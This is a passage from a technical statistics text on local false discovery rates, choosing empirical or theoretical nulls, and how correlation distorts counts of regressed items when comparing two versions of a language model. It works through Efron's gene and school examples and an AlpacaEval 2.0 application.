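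More data would lengthen the list without changing the number of regressed items. Efron projects that doubling the number of men in the study would lower the average of 0.68 to 0.44, and that tripling it would lower the average to 0.34. In the 6,000-item evaluation, going from 50 to 100 trials per version would move the centre of the regressed items from −2.5 to about −3.5. The 0.2 cutoff would then catch about 262 of the 360 regressed items instead of 126.

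When many of the changes are small, the count tends to be too low. The *locfdr Vignette* (Efron, Turnbull and Narasimhan, 2015), the manual for Efron's software, works through 2,000 simulated cases, of which 200 have real effects of varying size. At the 0.2 cutoff the program lists 110 cases, and only 4 are false alarms. It estimates the total at 144 with the default settings, which fit the null distribution to the data, and at 130 with the standard normal null. Both estimates are closer to 200 than the 110 listed cases, but they are still 28% and 35% too low. Some real effects are so small that their z-values fall among those of the null cases, so the fit treats them as null.

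### Where independence matters

None of the formulas above requires independent items. The densities describe how often each z-value occurs, regardless of the other items' z-values. The derivation of the count relies only on the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, which holds for dependent items too. Efron notes that the unchanged items can have different densities, as long as those densities average to f0.

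Independence matters when estimating f. The Poisson fit treats the bin counts as independent, and the fitted curve is a good estimate of f only if the histogram from this one comparison is close to the expected histogram. With thousands of items, independence ensures this, but so does what Storey and Tibshirani call *weak dependence*, in which the effect of the dependence fades as the number of tests grows. They argue that genes are weakly dependent because they act together in small groups. Xiang and colleagues likewise find that standard estimates of f still work under mild dependence, but warn that strong dependence is a complication.

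The margins of error depend on independence much more directly. Efron and colleagues say that the standard errors their program reports for the local rate assume independent z-values and are usually too small. The standard deviation of 52 items calculated above has the same weakness.

The count also requires the right f0, the distribution of z-values for unchanged items. The evaluator sees only the combined histogram, so they have to know f0 or estimate it. Even if each unchanged item's z-value follows the standard normal distribution, correlation between items can make the spread of their z-values in one comparison narrower or wider than that distribution predicts.

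### An application with six judgements per prompt

Perets and Mannor (2026), in *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces*, applied local false discovery rates to a language-model benchmark with very few observations per item. The benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 prompts. For each prompt, a language model judges whether a challenger's answer is better than a stored answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Perets and Mannor randomly split 12 challengers into two groups of six. Their data were the number of models in the first group that failed to beat GPT-4 on each prompt. They used the second group to label the prompts for checking the results. A prompt counted as a real effect if most of the second group beat GPT-4 on it, and as null otherwise.

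With six judgements, the smallest possible p-value is 1/7, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure cannot report anything at the 10% target. Perets and Mannor instead ran the procedure on a makeshift score, the share of challengers that lost, and it reported 48 prompts. Their two rules based on local rates reported 167 and 168. According to the answer key, about 4% of the prompts these two rules reported were false alarms. The rules found about 31% of the real effects, compared with 9% for the makeshift score.

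The null hypothesis is that a prompt does not systematically distinguish better models from worse ones, and a reported prompt is one where newer models tend to beat GPT-4. This is different from testing whether a new version got worse. The six judgements come from six different models with one answer each, so they cannot be used to measure how any one model's answers vary from trial to trial.

The fitted model also matches the data poorly. Perets and Mannor estimate that 79% of the prompts are null, and assume that on a null prompt every number of losses from zero to six is equally likely. Null prompts alone should then produce 0.79 × 805/7, or about 91, clean sweeps by the challengers. But there were only 48, a count we can infer because the makeshift score could report only clean sweeps at a 10% target. With the published settings, the local rate for a clean sweep is about 0.66, so it is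 hard to see how a rule that keeps the average local rate below 0.1 could report 167 prompts. The published detection rates also imply that about 510 prompts, or 64%, are marked as real effects in the answer key, compared with the model's estimate of 21%.

The choice of f0 may be part of the problem. If each challenger had an independent 50% chance of winning on a null prompt, all six would win on one null prompt in 64, not one in seven. The expected number of clean sweeps from null prompts would then be about 10 instead of 91.

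## Choosing the null: what an unchanged item looks like

The 6,000-item example assumed that the z-values of unchanged items follow the standard normal distribution. With real data, the evaluator has to choose this distribution, and a different choice can reduce the number of discoveries from more than a hundred to none.

### Three possible nulls

The *theoretical null* is the standard normal distribution, N(0, 1), which the z-values should follow in theory if nothing changed and the trials are independent. To build the *permutation null*, the evaluator randomly shuffles the version labels on each item's 2K answers, keeping K per version, recalculates the z-value, and repeats this many times. Fisher's exact test does the same calculation without the random draws. The *empirical null* is a normal distribution, N(δ0, σ0²). The evaluator estimates its centre δ0 and standard deviation σ0 from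 the bulk of the observed z-values.

The permutation null corrects for unusual measurement distributions, including the coarse scores that come from few trials, but for little else. In the breast cancer (BRCA) study, the gene measurements were clearly skewed, and the z-values had a standard deviation of about 1.5 instead of 1. Efron shuffled the patients between the two groups and got a null close to N(0, 1), so skewness did not explain the extra width.

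Efron lists other possible reasons that shuffling cannot detect. Unmeasured differences between the groups, such as age or general health, may affect some genes more than others. Measurements within a group may also depend on each other, as they did in the BRCA study. In an evaluation, if a version's 50 answers to an item were really 25 answers that each appeared twice, the true standard error would be √2 times the calculated one, and the z-values of unchanged items would have a standard deviation of 1.41. Shuffling the 50 answers one by one would miss this. Correlation between items can also make the null too wide or too narrow.

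### Fitting a null to the central z-values

Efron's empirical null relies on what he calls the *zero assumption*, that most of the z-values near zero come from null cases. The density f(z) near zero should then be roughly π0 times a normal curve, and the logarithm of a normal curve is a quadratic:

log f(z) ≈ a + bz − cz²

His "geometric" method estimates f as before, finds the quadratic that best matches its logarithm near zero, and solves for the null:

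σ0² = 1/(2c), δ0 = b/(2c), π0 = σ0 √(2π) × exp(a + δ0²/(2σ0²))

(The π without a subscript is the usual 3.14.) Efron applied this to a study of 7,680 genes in four men with HIV and four without, and got δ0 = −0.107, σ0 = 0.753 and π0 = 0.931. Fixing the null at N(0, 1) instead gave π0 = 1.20, which is impossible. The histogram's central peak is about 20% taller than a standard normal curve would be even if every gene were null.

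His "analytic" method assumes that every case with a z-value in some interval around zero is null. It then finds the δ0, σ0 and π0 that best fit the number and positions of the z-values in that interval. For the HIV data it gave δ0 = −0.120, σ0 = 0.787 and π0 = 0.956. Cai objected that the method seems quite sensitive to the choice of interval.

Some such assumption is necessary because the histogram alone can't determine π0. Suppose we relabel half of the changed items in the 6,000-item evaluation as unchanged. The null proportion rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the null distribution gains a small bump on each side, and the number of regressed items drops from 360 to 180. The histogram stays the same, so more data could not show which description is right. Efron rules out the relabelled version by requiring the null to be a normal curve that accounts for the centre of the histogram.

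Kenneth Rice and David Spiegelhalter (2008), in a comment on Efron's paper, set the local false discovery rate to exactly 1 in a central region and let it decline on either side. Their results were close to Efron's on four of his examples. The agreement supports his curve-fitting but doesn't test the zero assumption, because their model includes a stricter version of it.

The fit treats changed cases with z-values near zero as null, so it undercounts changed cases. In Efron's simulations with 1,500 cases, 150 (10%) of which had real effects, the two methods estimated π0 at 0.92 and 0.93 on average, which implies 120 and 105 changed cases.

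The empirical null is also less precise. In the same simulations, it raised the standard error of the estimated local rate at z = 3 from about 0.01 to 0.03. Efron reports that the standard error is two to three times as large near his reporting cutoff of 0.2, and that nearly all of the increase comes from estimating δ0 and σ0. For a count of regressed items, the centre, δ0, matters most. Its geometric estimate had a standard deviation of 0.056 with 1,500 cases, which suggests about 0.028 with 6,000. An error of that size would move about 60 items from one side of the centre to the other, changing a count of 360 regressed items by about 60.

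### How much the choice matters

Efron ran the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at q = 10% on two gene studies, first with the theoretical null and then with the empirical one:

| Study | Genes reported with the theoretical null | Genes reported with the empirical null |
|---|---|---|
| BRCA | 107 | 0 |
| HIV | 22 | 180 |

The central peak of the BRCA histogram is much wider than N(0, 1), so z-values that look extreme under N(0, 1) are ordinary in this study. In the HIV data, the peak is narrower than N(0, 1). A z-value of −3 is then 3.8 null standard deviations below the centre, and its two-sided p-value falls from 0.0027 to about 0.0001.

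Researchers had used the BRCA data to compare statistical methods, assuming that a better method finds more genes. Efron's result undermines that assumption, but it doesn't prove that no genes differed. If a third of the genes differed slightly, as several estimates quoted earlier suggest, their z-values would widen the centre of the histogram, and the empirical null would widen to include them. This is probably also why locfdr, which fits the null by default, disagreed with the four other methods used on these data.

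The choice of null doesn't always make such a large difference. For the prostate cancer data, the analytic method gave δ0 = 0.00 and σ0 = 1.06, close enough to N(0, 1) for Efron to trust the theoretical null.

### The comparison of 3,748 schools

The closest analogue to a model upgrade among Efron's examples is the comparison of California high schools mentioned earlier, because each case is a difference between two pass rates. The typical gap that he subtracted was 0.192, the difference between the median pass rates of advantaged and disadvantaged students. Each school's z-value is therefore

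z = (p_adv − p_dis − 0.192) / √(p_adv(1 − p_adv)/n_adv + p_dis(1 − p_dis)/n_dis)

Here p_adv and p_dis are the two pass rates, and n_adv and n_dis are the numbers of students. The null hypothesis is therefore that a school has the typical gap, not that it has no gap.

Suppose 70% of a school's 200 advantaged students passed and 35% of its 100 disadvantaged students did. The gap is 0.35, which is 0.158 more than the typical gap. The standard error is 0.058, so z = 2.74. Under the theoretical null, this has a two-sided p-value of 0.006, which would usually count as strong evidence that the school is unusual.

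The school looks much less unusual when compared with the histogram of all the schools. Efron's empirical null was N(−0.35, 1.51²), about one and a half times as wide as the theoretical null. Under this null, the school is only 2.05 standard deviations from the centre, and its p-value is 0.04. If every school followed the empirical null, about 200 of the 3,748 would have z-values beyond 3 in either direction, compared with about 10 under the theoretical null.

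With the empirical null, 75 schools had a local false discovery rate below 0.2, 30 with unusually low z-values and 45 with unusually high ones. The theoretical null gave eight times as many "significant" schools, which Efron says "looks completely untrustworthy to me". He thinks the sampling rules out correlation between schools as the cause of the extra width. That leaves unmeasured differences between schools, or dependence between students at the same school.

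Carl Morris (2008), in another comment on the paper, questioned whether a group of null schools existed at all. It is hard to believe that a large share of schools have exactly the same gap. If the true gaps vary, large schools will tend to be the outliers because their estimated gaps have smaller standard errors. With pass rates near 50%, a gap 2 percentage points above the typical one gives a z-value of about 0.3 in a school with 100 students in each group, but about 1.3 in a school with 2,000 in each group. Efron (2008) conceded in his *Rejoinder* that size could matter in this way. He had already written that one could reasonably estimate each school's gap instead of sorting schools into null and non-null.

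### When every item has moved a little

Morris's objection applies even more strongly to model upgrades. Retraining alters the whole model, so it may slightly change nearly every item's pass probability. The null hypothesis of "no change at all" could then be false for every item.

The theoretical null behaves badly in this situation. Suppose that every pass probability starts near 0.5 and drifts up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. More trials shrink the noise but not the drift, so the z-values spread out:

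| Trials per version (K) | Standard deviation of the z-values | Items out of 6,000 with z beyond ±3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 | 20 |
| 50 | 1.12 | 44 |
| 200 | 1.41 | 203 |
| 1,000 | 2.45 | about 1,320 |

If nothing had changed, about 16 items would be beyond ±3 for any large K. The extra items aren't false alarms, strictly speaking, because they did change. But an evaluator who wants to know what the upgrade broke probably doesn't want a list that grows with the amount of testing.

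Efron's *one-group model* describes this situation: each case's true effect is drawn from one continuous distribution, with no separate group at exactly zero. In his example, measured in standard errors, 90% of the effects are scattered around 0 and 10% around 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. With the signs reversed, this corresponds to the K = 50 row of the table, except that a tenth of the items fell by about 25 points.

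In this example every item changed, and about 55% regressed, counting those that fell only slightly. Efron's method fits a null with a standard deviation of 1.14 and estimates π0 as 0.93, which implies that 7% of the items changed. Matching N(0, 1) to the histogram at zero would imply that 19% changed. The 7% is closer to the 10% that fell a long way, and Efron shows that the local rates from the empirical null closely track the true chance that an item has an effect of less than 1.5, while the rates from the theoretical null are far off.

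With an empirical null, we thus count the items that changed by an unusual amount for that upgrade. A more disruptive upgrade that moves all the items further will have a wider null, and may therefore appear to have fewer regressed items. When we use a separate empirical null for each upgrade, we judge their items by different standards.

Morris suggested fixing the standard in advance with an *interval null*, which treats any effect smaller than some chosen k as null. In a version of one of Efron's examples, Morris selected the 63 of 3,000 genes with z-values of at least 3.5. About 98% of these had some positive effect and 95% had an effect above 2 standard errors, but only about 60% had one above 2.8. For a model upgrade, k could be a fall of 5 or 10 percentage points, depending on what would matter to the people using the model. Efron called this part of Morris's comment "especially pertinent",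 but he had not found a stable general way to estimate the distribution of true effects from noisy z-values, which the method requires.

### A uniform loss disappears into the centre

The empirical null can also miss a loss completely. Suppose all 6,000 items start near 0.5 and each loses exactly 2 percentage points of pass probability. With 50 trials per version, the standard error of the difference is 10 points, so the z-values centre on −0.2. The fit gives δ0 = −0.2 and finds no regressed items, although all of them regressed. The theoretical null does little better, because about 3,476 items have negative z-values, only 476 more than the 3,000 expected by chance.

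This loss is easy to detect from the average score. If the items are independent, the standard error of the average change is about 0.13 points, so a fall of 2 points is about 15 standard errors from zero. Reports should therefore always give the average change alongside a count based on an empirical null. In the school data, the list of 75 unusual schools likewise does not show the 19-point gap that Efron subtracted at the start.

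Removing a shared shift is sensible when the shift is noise, but in a model upgrade it may be the loss that the evaluator is looking for. In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance*, Basu, Saretto and colleagues (2021) simulated 5,000 tests at a time with a random shift common to the null cases. They wanted no more than a 5% chance that over a tenth of the discoveries were false. Two existing methods far exceeded this limit with the theoretical null. Both did better after the researchers re-centred the test statistics on their average, although one became very conservative.

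### Assuming a single peak instead

Stephens (2016) criticised the zero assumption in *False discovery rates*. If all the z-values near zero belong to null cases, changed cases can't have z-values near zero. But if an effect of exactly zero is plausible, effects very close to zero should be plausible too. He therefore assumes that the distribution of true effects has a single peak, at zero. His method, *adaptive shrinkage*, finds the distribution of this shape that best fits the estimated effects and their standard errors. It also favours the largest null proportion consistent with the data, to avoid overstating the number of discoveries.

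He illustrates the difference with simulated data in which no case is null. The true effects and the noise each follow a standard normal distribution, so the z-values have a standard deviation of 1.41. Matching N(0, 1) to the histogram at zero would put the null proportion at 71%. An empirical null would fit the entire histogram and put the proportion at 100%. Stephens raises the null proportion only until the changed cases would start to show a dip at zero. This happens at about 35%, which is still well above the true value of zero but much closer than the other two estimates.

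In simulations with many null proportions and six distributions of effects, his method gave the smallest and most accurate estimates of those he compared. The estimates were at or above the true value whenever the effects had a single peak, but could be slightly too low when the effects had two. *A practical guide to methods controlling false discoveries in computational biology* likewise found only a slight excess of false discoveries when the single-peak assumption was wrong. General retraining may well produce changes with a single peak. A new rule that makes the model refuse 200 items it used to answer would add a second peak far below zero.

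No method can detect changes that are small enough. With 50 trials, a fall from 0.80 to 0.79 gives a typical z-value of −0.125, which is indistinguishable from no change. Stephens concludes that the data can give an upper limit on π0 but no lower limit, since every effect might be tiny but nonzero.

He therefore prefers to ask about an effect's direction. His *local false sign rate* is the chance of being wrong when forced to call an effect positive or negative. If an effect has a 95% chance of being negative, a 3% chance of being zero and a 2% chance of being positive, the local false discovery rate is 3% and the local false sign rate is 5%. The sign rate depends less on π0, and it suits regressions, which are changes in one direction. But counting every item that probably fell would include tiny declines. With Stephens's estimated distribution of effects, which Efron lacked for Morris's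 interval null, the evaluator can instead calculate each item's chance of having fallen by more than, say, 5 points, and add up those chances.

### Items stuck at zero

Floor and ceiling items cause a different problem. With mid-p-values, their z-values of zero form a spike in the histogram, which can make the fitted null far too narrow.

In *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, Roquain and Verzelen (2019) estimate the centre of the null by the median z-value, and σ0 by the median distance from that centre divided by 0.674. If no items changed but 30% have z-values of exactly zero and the rest follow N(0, 1), the estimate of σ0 falls from 1 to 0.54. An item with a z-value of −2 would then appear to be 3.7 standard deviations below the centre. If more than half of the z-values are zero, as they would be in the two MMLU-Pro comparisons described earlier, the estimated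 σ0 is zero and every other item looks changed.

The evaluator can avoid this by fitting the null without the items on which all 2K answers agree, then adding those items back to the total. Leaving them out of the fit does not distort the overall spread. For any unchanged item with at least one right and one wrong answer, shuffling the answers gives z-values with a standard deviation of √(2K/(2K − 1)), which is 1.05 for K = 5 and almost exactly 1 for K = 50.

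The shape remains a problem when K is small. With five trials per version, an item with one wrong answer out of ten must have a z-value of +1.05 or −1.05, never one near zero. Many such items would leave gaps in the part of the histogram that Efron's method relies on. The permutation null reproduces these gaps exactly, so it is the better starting point for evaluations with few trials.

Other ways of selecting items can do more damage. In his comment on Efron's paper, Yoav Benjamini (2008) found that all three gene studies he checked had discarded genes before the analysis. The BRCA researchers measured 5,361 genes but analysed only 3,226, and the HIV researchers kept only the most variable genes. Such filtering tends to remove null cases from the centre of the histogram, so he considered it "very precarious" to infer the tails of the null from the remaining genes.

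Evaluators could easily make a similar mistake by keeping only the items that the old version passed every time. An unchanged item with a pass probability of 0.8 passes all five trials about a third of the time. If evaluators also use those five trials in the comparison, the item's pass rate will appear to fall by 20 points on average. Using separate trials to choose the items prevents this.

Benjamini said he was more comfortable with a theoretical null that had been properly checked than with an estimated one. Efron agreed in principle but called this a "counsel of perfection", often unattainable in cases like the school data. Evaluators are in a better position because they can run the old version against itself and measure how wide the null is when nothing has changed.

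### When the data can reveal the null

Cai's main objection in 2008 was that fitting the centre depends on changed cases being rare. When they are common, the estimates generally do not approach the true null even with unlimited data. He and Jiashun Jin had developed an alternative based on Fourier analysis, which splits the histogram into waves of different frequencies. If the effects of the changed cases are spread out smoothly, they contribute little at high frequencies, so the high frequencies mostly reflect the null. Efron thought this method also seemed to give good estimates.

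Roquain and Verzelen later gave more exact limits. They considered n independent z-values, of which at most k come from changed cases and may have any distribution. A procedure that has to estimate a normal null can do as well as Benjamini-Hochberg with the true null if k is much smaller than n/log n, but no such procedure can if k is much larger. For 6,000 items, n/log n is about 690, but the theorem leaves constant factors open, so this isn't a sharp limit. They warn against applying empirical nulls blindly when around 10% of cases have changed, which is the share in the 6,000-item evaluation. More than half of the cases must also be null, or the null may not be unique.

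Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that the z-values of changed cases have the same normal noise as those of null cases and differ only in their means. This assumption is roughly true of evaluation items with many trials. With enough data, an analyst can then estimate the null's width to any accuracy if fewer than half the cases have changed, and its centre if null cases outnumber changed ones by much more than √n.

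But "enough data" can mean an enormous number of items. When the share of changed items is fixed, the squared error that Kotekal and Gao can guarantee for the null's centre shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, so going from a thousand items to a million would reduce it by a factor of about two or three. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (2026) proves a related limit for confidence intervals when the null's width and the changed share are both unknown. The intervals' length must be at least of the order of σ0 × n^(−1/8), and at that rate, halving an interval takes 256 times as many items.

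These are worst-case results, and a particular dataset may be much easier. To check, Roquain and Verzelen start with an upper limit on the number of changed cases, calculate which nulls are compatible with the data, and see what Benjamini-Hochberg would report under each. If the reported cases barely change from one null to another, the analyst can rely on them. If some compatible null leads to no discoveries, they advise reporting none. For several datasets, the check ruled out N(0, 1) but not every normal null, which supports Efron's original suspicion of the textbook distribution. An evaluator could similarly recalculate the number of regressed items under each compatible null and report the range.

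## How correlation among unchanged items distorts the count

The theoretical null, N(0, 1), can be correct for every unchanged item and still be a poor description of the histogram of their z-values. If an evaluator repeated the whole comparison of two versions many times, each unchanged item's z-values would follow N(0, 1) across the repetitions. In practice the evaluator runs the comparison once and gets one z-value from each of thousands of items. The histogram of the unchanged items' z-values will look nearly like N(0, 1) if the items' errors are independent, but it can look very different if the errors are correlated.

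Two unchanged items are correlated if their z-values tend to rise and fall together when the comparison is repeated. Equal difficulty does not make them correlated. In the extreme case, all the unchanged items move in perfect step, so they might all have a z-value of −0.7 in one comparison and 1.2 in the next. Each item's z-value follows N(0, 1) exactly over many comparisons, but the histogram of these items in any one comparison is a single spike in a random place. Cai remarked that dependence makes the notion of a null distribution unclear. It could mean the distribution of one item's z-value over many comparisons or of many items' z-values in one comparison, and the count of regressed items depends on the second.

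Sun and Stephens (2018), in *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise*, used real measurements to show how large the effect can be. They took the activity of 10,000 genes in 119 human liver samples, drew two groups of five samples at random, and calculated a z-value for each gene's difference between the groups. Because the grouping was random, no gene truly differed. Over 10,000 repetitions, the z-values matched N(0, 1) closely on average, but the individual histograms varied greatly. Some were much too wide, some were too narrow, and some were lopsided. The distortion disappeared when Sun and Stephens drew the two groups separately for each gene, which removes the correlation between genes without changing the rest of the analysis.

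### A random shift and a random change of width

The statistician Armin Schwartzman worked out in 2010 what form the distortion takes. As Sun and Stephens set out his result, the histogram of a large number of unchanged items in one comparison is approximately

f(z) = φ(z) + W₁ φ′(z) + (W₂/√2) φ″(z) + (W₃/√6) φ‴(z) + …

where φ is the standard normal curve and φ′, φ″ and φ‴ are its successive derivatives. The W's are random numbers that average zero and take new values in each comparison. Their variances depend on the correlations ρ between pairs of items:

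variance of W₁ = average of ρ over all pairs
variance of W₂ = average of ρ² over all pairs

and so on with higher powers. The powers of a number below 1 shrink quickly, so the first few terms usually dominate. The result assumes that each pair of z-values is jointly normal.

The first term shifts the histogram sideways. A W₁ of 0.2 moves it about 0.2 to the left, which makes the new version look slightly worse on every item. If every pair of items has a correlation of 0.05, the shift has a standard deviation of √0.05, or about 0.22.

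The second term changes the width. A positive W₂ removes z-values from between −1 and 1 and adds them outside that range, mostly around ±1.7, and a negative W₂ does the opposite. Negative correlations contribute as much as positive ones because the variance depends on ρ². With this term alone, the variance of the z-values is 1 + √2 W₂. This matches a formula from Efron, who writes the width of the null as

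σ0² = 1 + √2 A

where A has mean zero and a standard deviation α, the typical size of the correlations. Efron (2007), in *Correlation and Large-Scale Simultaneous Significance Testing*, had already drawn attention to the problem, which he called "somewhat disconcerting".

In the breast cancer (BRCA) study, Efron estimated α at 0.153 from more than five million pairs of genes. That is as much correlation as if the genes fell into ten independent groups with a correlation of 0.5 within each. If A were 0.153, σ0 would be 1.10 and more than twice as many null genes as expected would have z-values below −3. In the HIV study, α was about 0.42. The unusually narrow null in that study (σ0 = 0.75) requires an A of about −0.31, which is well within the normal range.

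The same formula suggests that the BRCA histogram is too wide for correlation between genes to be the main cause. A standard deviation of 1.5 would require an A of 0.88, nearly six times α. Dependence between patients' measurements, mentioned earlier, and real differences in many genes are likelier explanations.

Efron's analysis has no shift term because he standardises each patient's measurements to have mean zero, which makes the average correlation between genes about zero. An evaluator could similarly subtract each run's average score, but this would also remove any real change in the average. Without that step, the average correlation may well be positive, and the shift can then distort the count more than the change in width does.

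### Weak correlation everywhere, strong correlation in small groups

The expansion depends on averages over all pairs of items, so correlation distorts the histogram only if it is *pervasive*, meaning that it links nearly all the items through some shared cause, though it need not be strong. *Local* correlation, confined to small groups of items, has little effect even when it is very strong. Sun and Stephens give the example of z-values that come in identical pairs, with no correlation between pairs. With thousands of such pairs, the histogram still looks like N(0, 1).

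The 6,000-item evaluation shows the size of the difference. Of its 5,400 unchanged items, 5,400 × 0.02275 = 123 should have z-values below −2 on average. If the items are independent, the variance of this number is 5,400 × 0.02275 × 0.97725 = 120, so its standard deviation is 11. Correlation adds twice the covariance of each pair of items, which Schwartzman's result gives as

0.00292 × (ρ + 2ρ² + 1.5ρ³ + …)

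for a cutoff of −2.

Suppose first that the unchanged items come in groups of ten, such as ten questions on the same passage, with a correlation of 0.5 within groups and none between them. There are 24,300 correlated pairs, each with a covariance of 0.00354. They add 172 to the variance, raising it to 292 and the standard deviation to 17.

Now suppose every pair has a correlation of 0.05. Each pair's covariance is 0.000161, 22 times smaller than before, but there are 14.6 million pairs, 600 times as many. Together they add about 4,690 to the variance, which raises the standard deviation to 69.

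| Correlation between unchanged items | Standard deviation of the number below −2 (123 expected) | Standard deviation of the number below 0 (2,700 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 37 |
| 0.5 within groups of ten | 17 | 73 |
| 0.05 between all pairs | 69 | 483 |

In the last case, a shared error one standard deviation in the bad direction shifts all the unchanged items by −0.22. About 185 of them then fall below −2, and an evaluator who subtracts the expected 123 will count the remaining 62 as regressions. A shared error of two standard deviations in the same direction puts about 300 below −2.

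Counting all the negative z-values, as in the earlier estimate of 359 regressed items, is even riskier. The shift of −0.22 gives 490 more unchanged items negative z-values and raises the estimate to about 850. An equal shift in the other direction lowers it to about −130, which is easier to recognize as an error because a count can't be negative. An empirical null would remove most of this error but, as described earlier, would also hide a uniform loss.

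Groups with an internal correlation of 0.5 would need about 250 items each to increase the standard deviation of the number of unchanged items below −2 as much as a correlation of 0.05 between all pairs does. A larger evaluation doesn't help when the correlation is between all pairs, though it does when the correlation is confined to small groups. Increasing the number of unchanged items from 5,400 to 54,000 while keeping groups of ten reduces the standard deviation from 14% of the expected number to 4%, but with a correlation of 0.05 between all pairs it stays at 56%.

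Correlation affects the average score just as badly. The uniform loss of 2 percentage points in the earlier example was easy to detect only because the items were independent. If every pair of items had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error of the average change would rise from about 0.13 percentage points to about 2.2, and the same loss could easily be noise.

### Why the null proportion suffers most

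Correlation harms the estimate of π0 more than it harms a list of regressed items. The next table shows the results of applying Storey's formula, with λ = 0.5, to the 6,000-item evaluation. The unchanged items are assumed to have no shift and to be correlated as in the BRCA study, so that a typical fluctuation gives their z-values a standard deviation of 1.10 or 0.89 instead of 1. The changed items are the same as before. The true values are 0.90 for π0 and 360 for the number of regressed items.

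| Standard deviation of the unchanged items' z-values | p-values above 0.5 | Estimated π0 | Estimated regressed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 3,011 | 1.00 | 59 |
| 1 | 2,720 | 0.907 | 339 |
| 1.10 | 2,500 | 0.833 | 559 |

The estimate ranges from 59 to 559 although the upgrade is the same in every row. The list of items with z-values below −2.89 changes much less, because few unchanged items lie that far out. It contains about 3 false alarms when the width is 0.89, about 10 when it is 1 and about 24 when it is 1.10, so the share of false alarms ranges from 2% to 16%. The estimate of π0 comes from the middle of the histogram, where a change of a few per cent involves hundreds of items.

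Sun and Stephens found the same weakness in four published methods that assume independence, including Stephens's adaptive shrinkage. They simulated 10,000 true effects, 60% of them exactly zero, and added noise from four of their liver histograms. All four methods did reasonably well when the same effects were given independent noise instead. When the correlated noise was too wide, the methods treated the extra width as real effects and overestimated the spread of the effects. When it was too narrow, they underestimated the spread. The methods' estimates of the null proportion were particularly inaccurate, even for a histogram that did not look badly distorted. Sun and Stephens chose the four histograms to illustrate common patterns, so the experiment does not show how often the methods fail.

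The false regressions also tend to have moderate z-values. The middle of one liver histogram looked more like a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.6 than like N(0, 1). If the whole histogram had followed that wider curve, about 43 of the 10,000 genes would have passed the Bonferroni threshold, but none did. Correlation had widened what Sun and Stephens call the "shoulders" of the distribution but not its tails. Correlation is therefore fairly unlikely to explain a z-value of −5. But about 230 of the 359 estimated regressions in the 6,000-item evaluation came from items with z-values between −2.89 and 0, where correlation can raise or lower the count the most.

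Correlation may explain why methods disagreed widely in a study of mouse hearts, which compared two tissue samples from the left ventricle with two from the right. At an FDR of 10%, adaptive shrinkage flagged all 17,191 genes as different, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flagged 4,130, and two methods that partly account for correlation flagged none. Nobody knows how many genes truly differed, but the histogram was too wide only in the shoulders, which is the pattern that correlation produces.

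### Error rates that hold only on average

Correlation, however strong, doesn't bias the histogram, because expected values add in the same way whether or not the items are independent. Efron argued in his rejoinder that false discovery rates (FDRs) "remain relatively unbiased in the face of correlation" for the same reason, since they are basically ratios of expected values. In his view, only the exact proof that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR needs some form of independence.

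That proof also extends to some forms of positive dependence, a result Sun and Stephens credit to a 2001 paper by Benjamini and Yekutieli. The condition is roughly that a higher value for one null item must never make high values for other items less likely. One-sided tests on jointly normal z-values meet this condition if no null item is negatively correlated with any other item.

Benjamini and Yekutieli also proved that a stricter version works under any dependence. It divides the target q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 6,000 items the divisor is 9.3, so a target of 10% becomes 1.1%. In the 6,000-item evaluation with one-sided tests, this would cut the list of regressed items from about 150 to about 32. Sun and Stephens describe the stricter version as excessively conservative and rarely used.

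Correcting for correlation may be unnecessary. Sun and Stephens simulated thousands of data sets with the correlations of real liver genes, using six distributions of true effects and three null proportions. The average proportion of false discoveries from the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure never exceeded the 10% target, although no known theorem covers such correlations. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (2010) likewise says the procedure performs as claimed "even under substantial correlation", when discussing brain scans in which neighbouring locations clearly had similar z-values. But it adds that correlation makes the estimated false discovery rate less dependable.

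Controlling the average share of false discoveries can do very little to limit that share in a single comparison. Suppose again that all 6,000 items are unchanged and perfectly correlated, and that the evaluator runs one-sided tests at q = 5%. In 95% of comparisons the procedure reports nothing, and in the other 5% it reports every item as regressed. The false discovery rate averages over all these comparisons, so it is exactly the intended 5%.

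Efron simulated a more realistic version of this. In each of 1,000 simulations, he generated 3,000 z-values. Of these, 2,700 were null and correlated to the same degree as the BRCA genes, and the other 300 had real effects centred on 2.5. He then ran the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at q = 10% with the theoretical null. The share of false alarms among the flagged values averaged 0.091, close to the target, but it averaged 0.03 in the 5% of simulations with the narrowest central histograms and 0.29 in the 5% with the widest.

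Efron finds this somewhat reassuring because the analyst can see the histogram's width, which gives some warning that the 10% is misleading. But the warning is ambiguous because real changes also widen the histogram. In the 6,000-item evaluation with no correlation, the 600 changed items increase the central width (half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles) from 1 to about 1.14, which is more than a typical fluctuation from BRCA-like correlation would add.

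*Sources of variation in false discovery rate estimation include sample size, correlation, and inherent differences between groups* reports the same confusion in simulated gene studies. Larger blocks of correlated genes made Efron's A more variable, as his theory predicts. But A was almost always positive, and it rose sharply with the share of genes that truly differed. Someone who took A purely as a measure of correlation would have mistaken real differences for noise.

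Schwartzman made a similar point in a discussion of Efron's work. According to Sun and Stephens, he used the first three terms of his expansion to calculate that correlation can widen a single-peaked histogram only to a standard deviation of about 1.3. A wider histogram may indicate real changes. This limit helps with extreme cases like the BRCA data, but a standard deviation of 1.1 or 1.2 could come from either correlation or real changes.

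### How pessimistic to be

In *Correlation Between Gene Expression Levels and Limitations of the Empirical Bayes Methodology*, Qiu, Klebanov and Yakovlev (2005) resampled real and simulated gene data. They found that correlation could strongly affect methods that pool test statistics across genes, including those based on the two-groups model. The number of genes identified as different varied greatly from sample to sample. Efron cites their paper as a "gloomier assessment" than his own.

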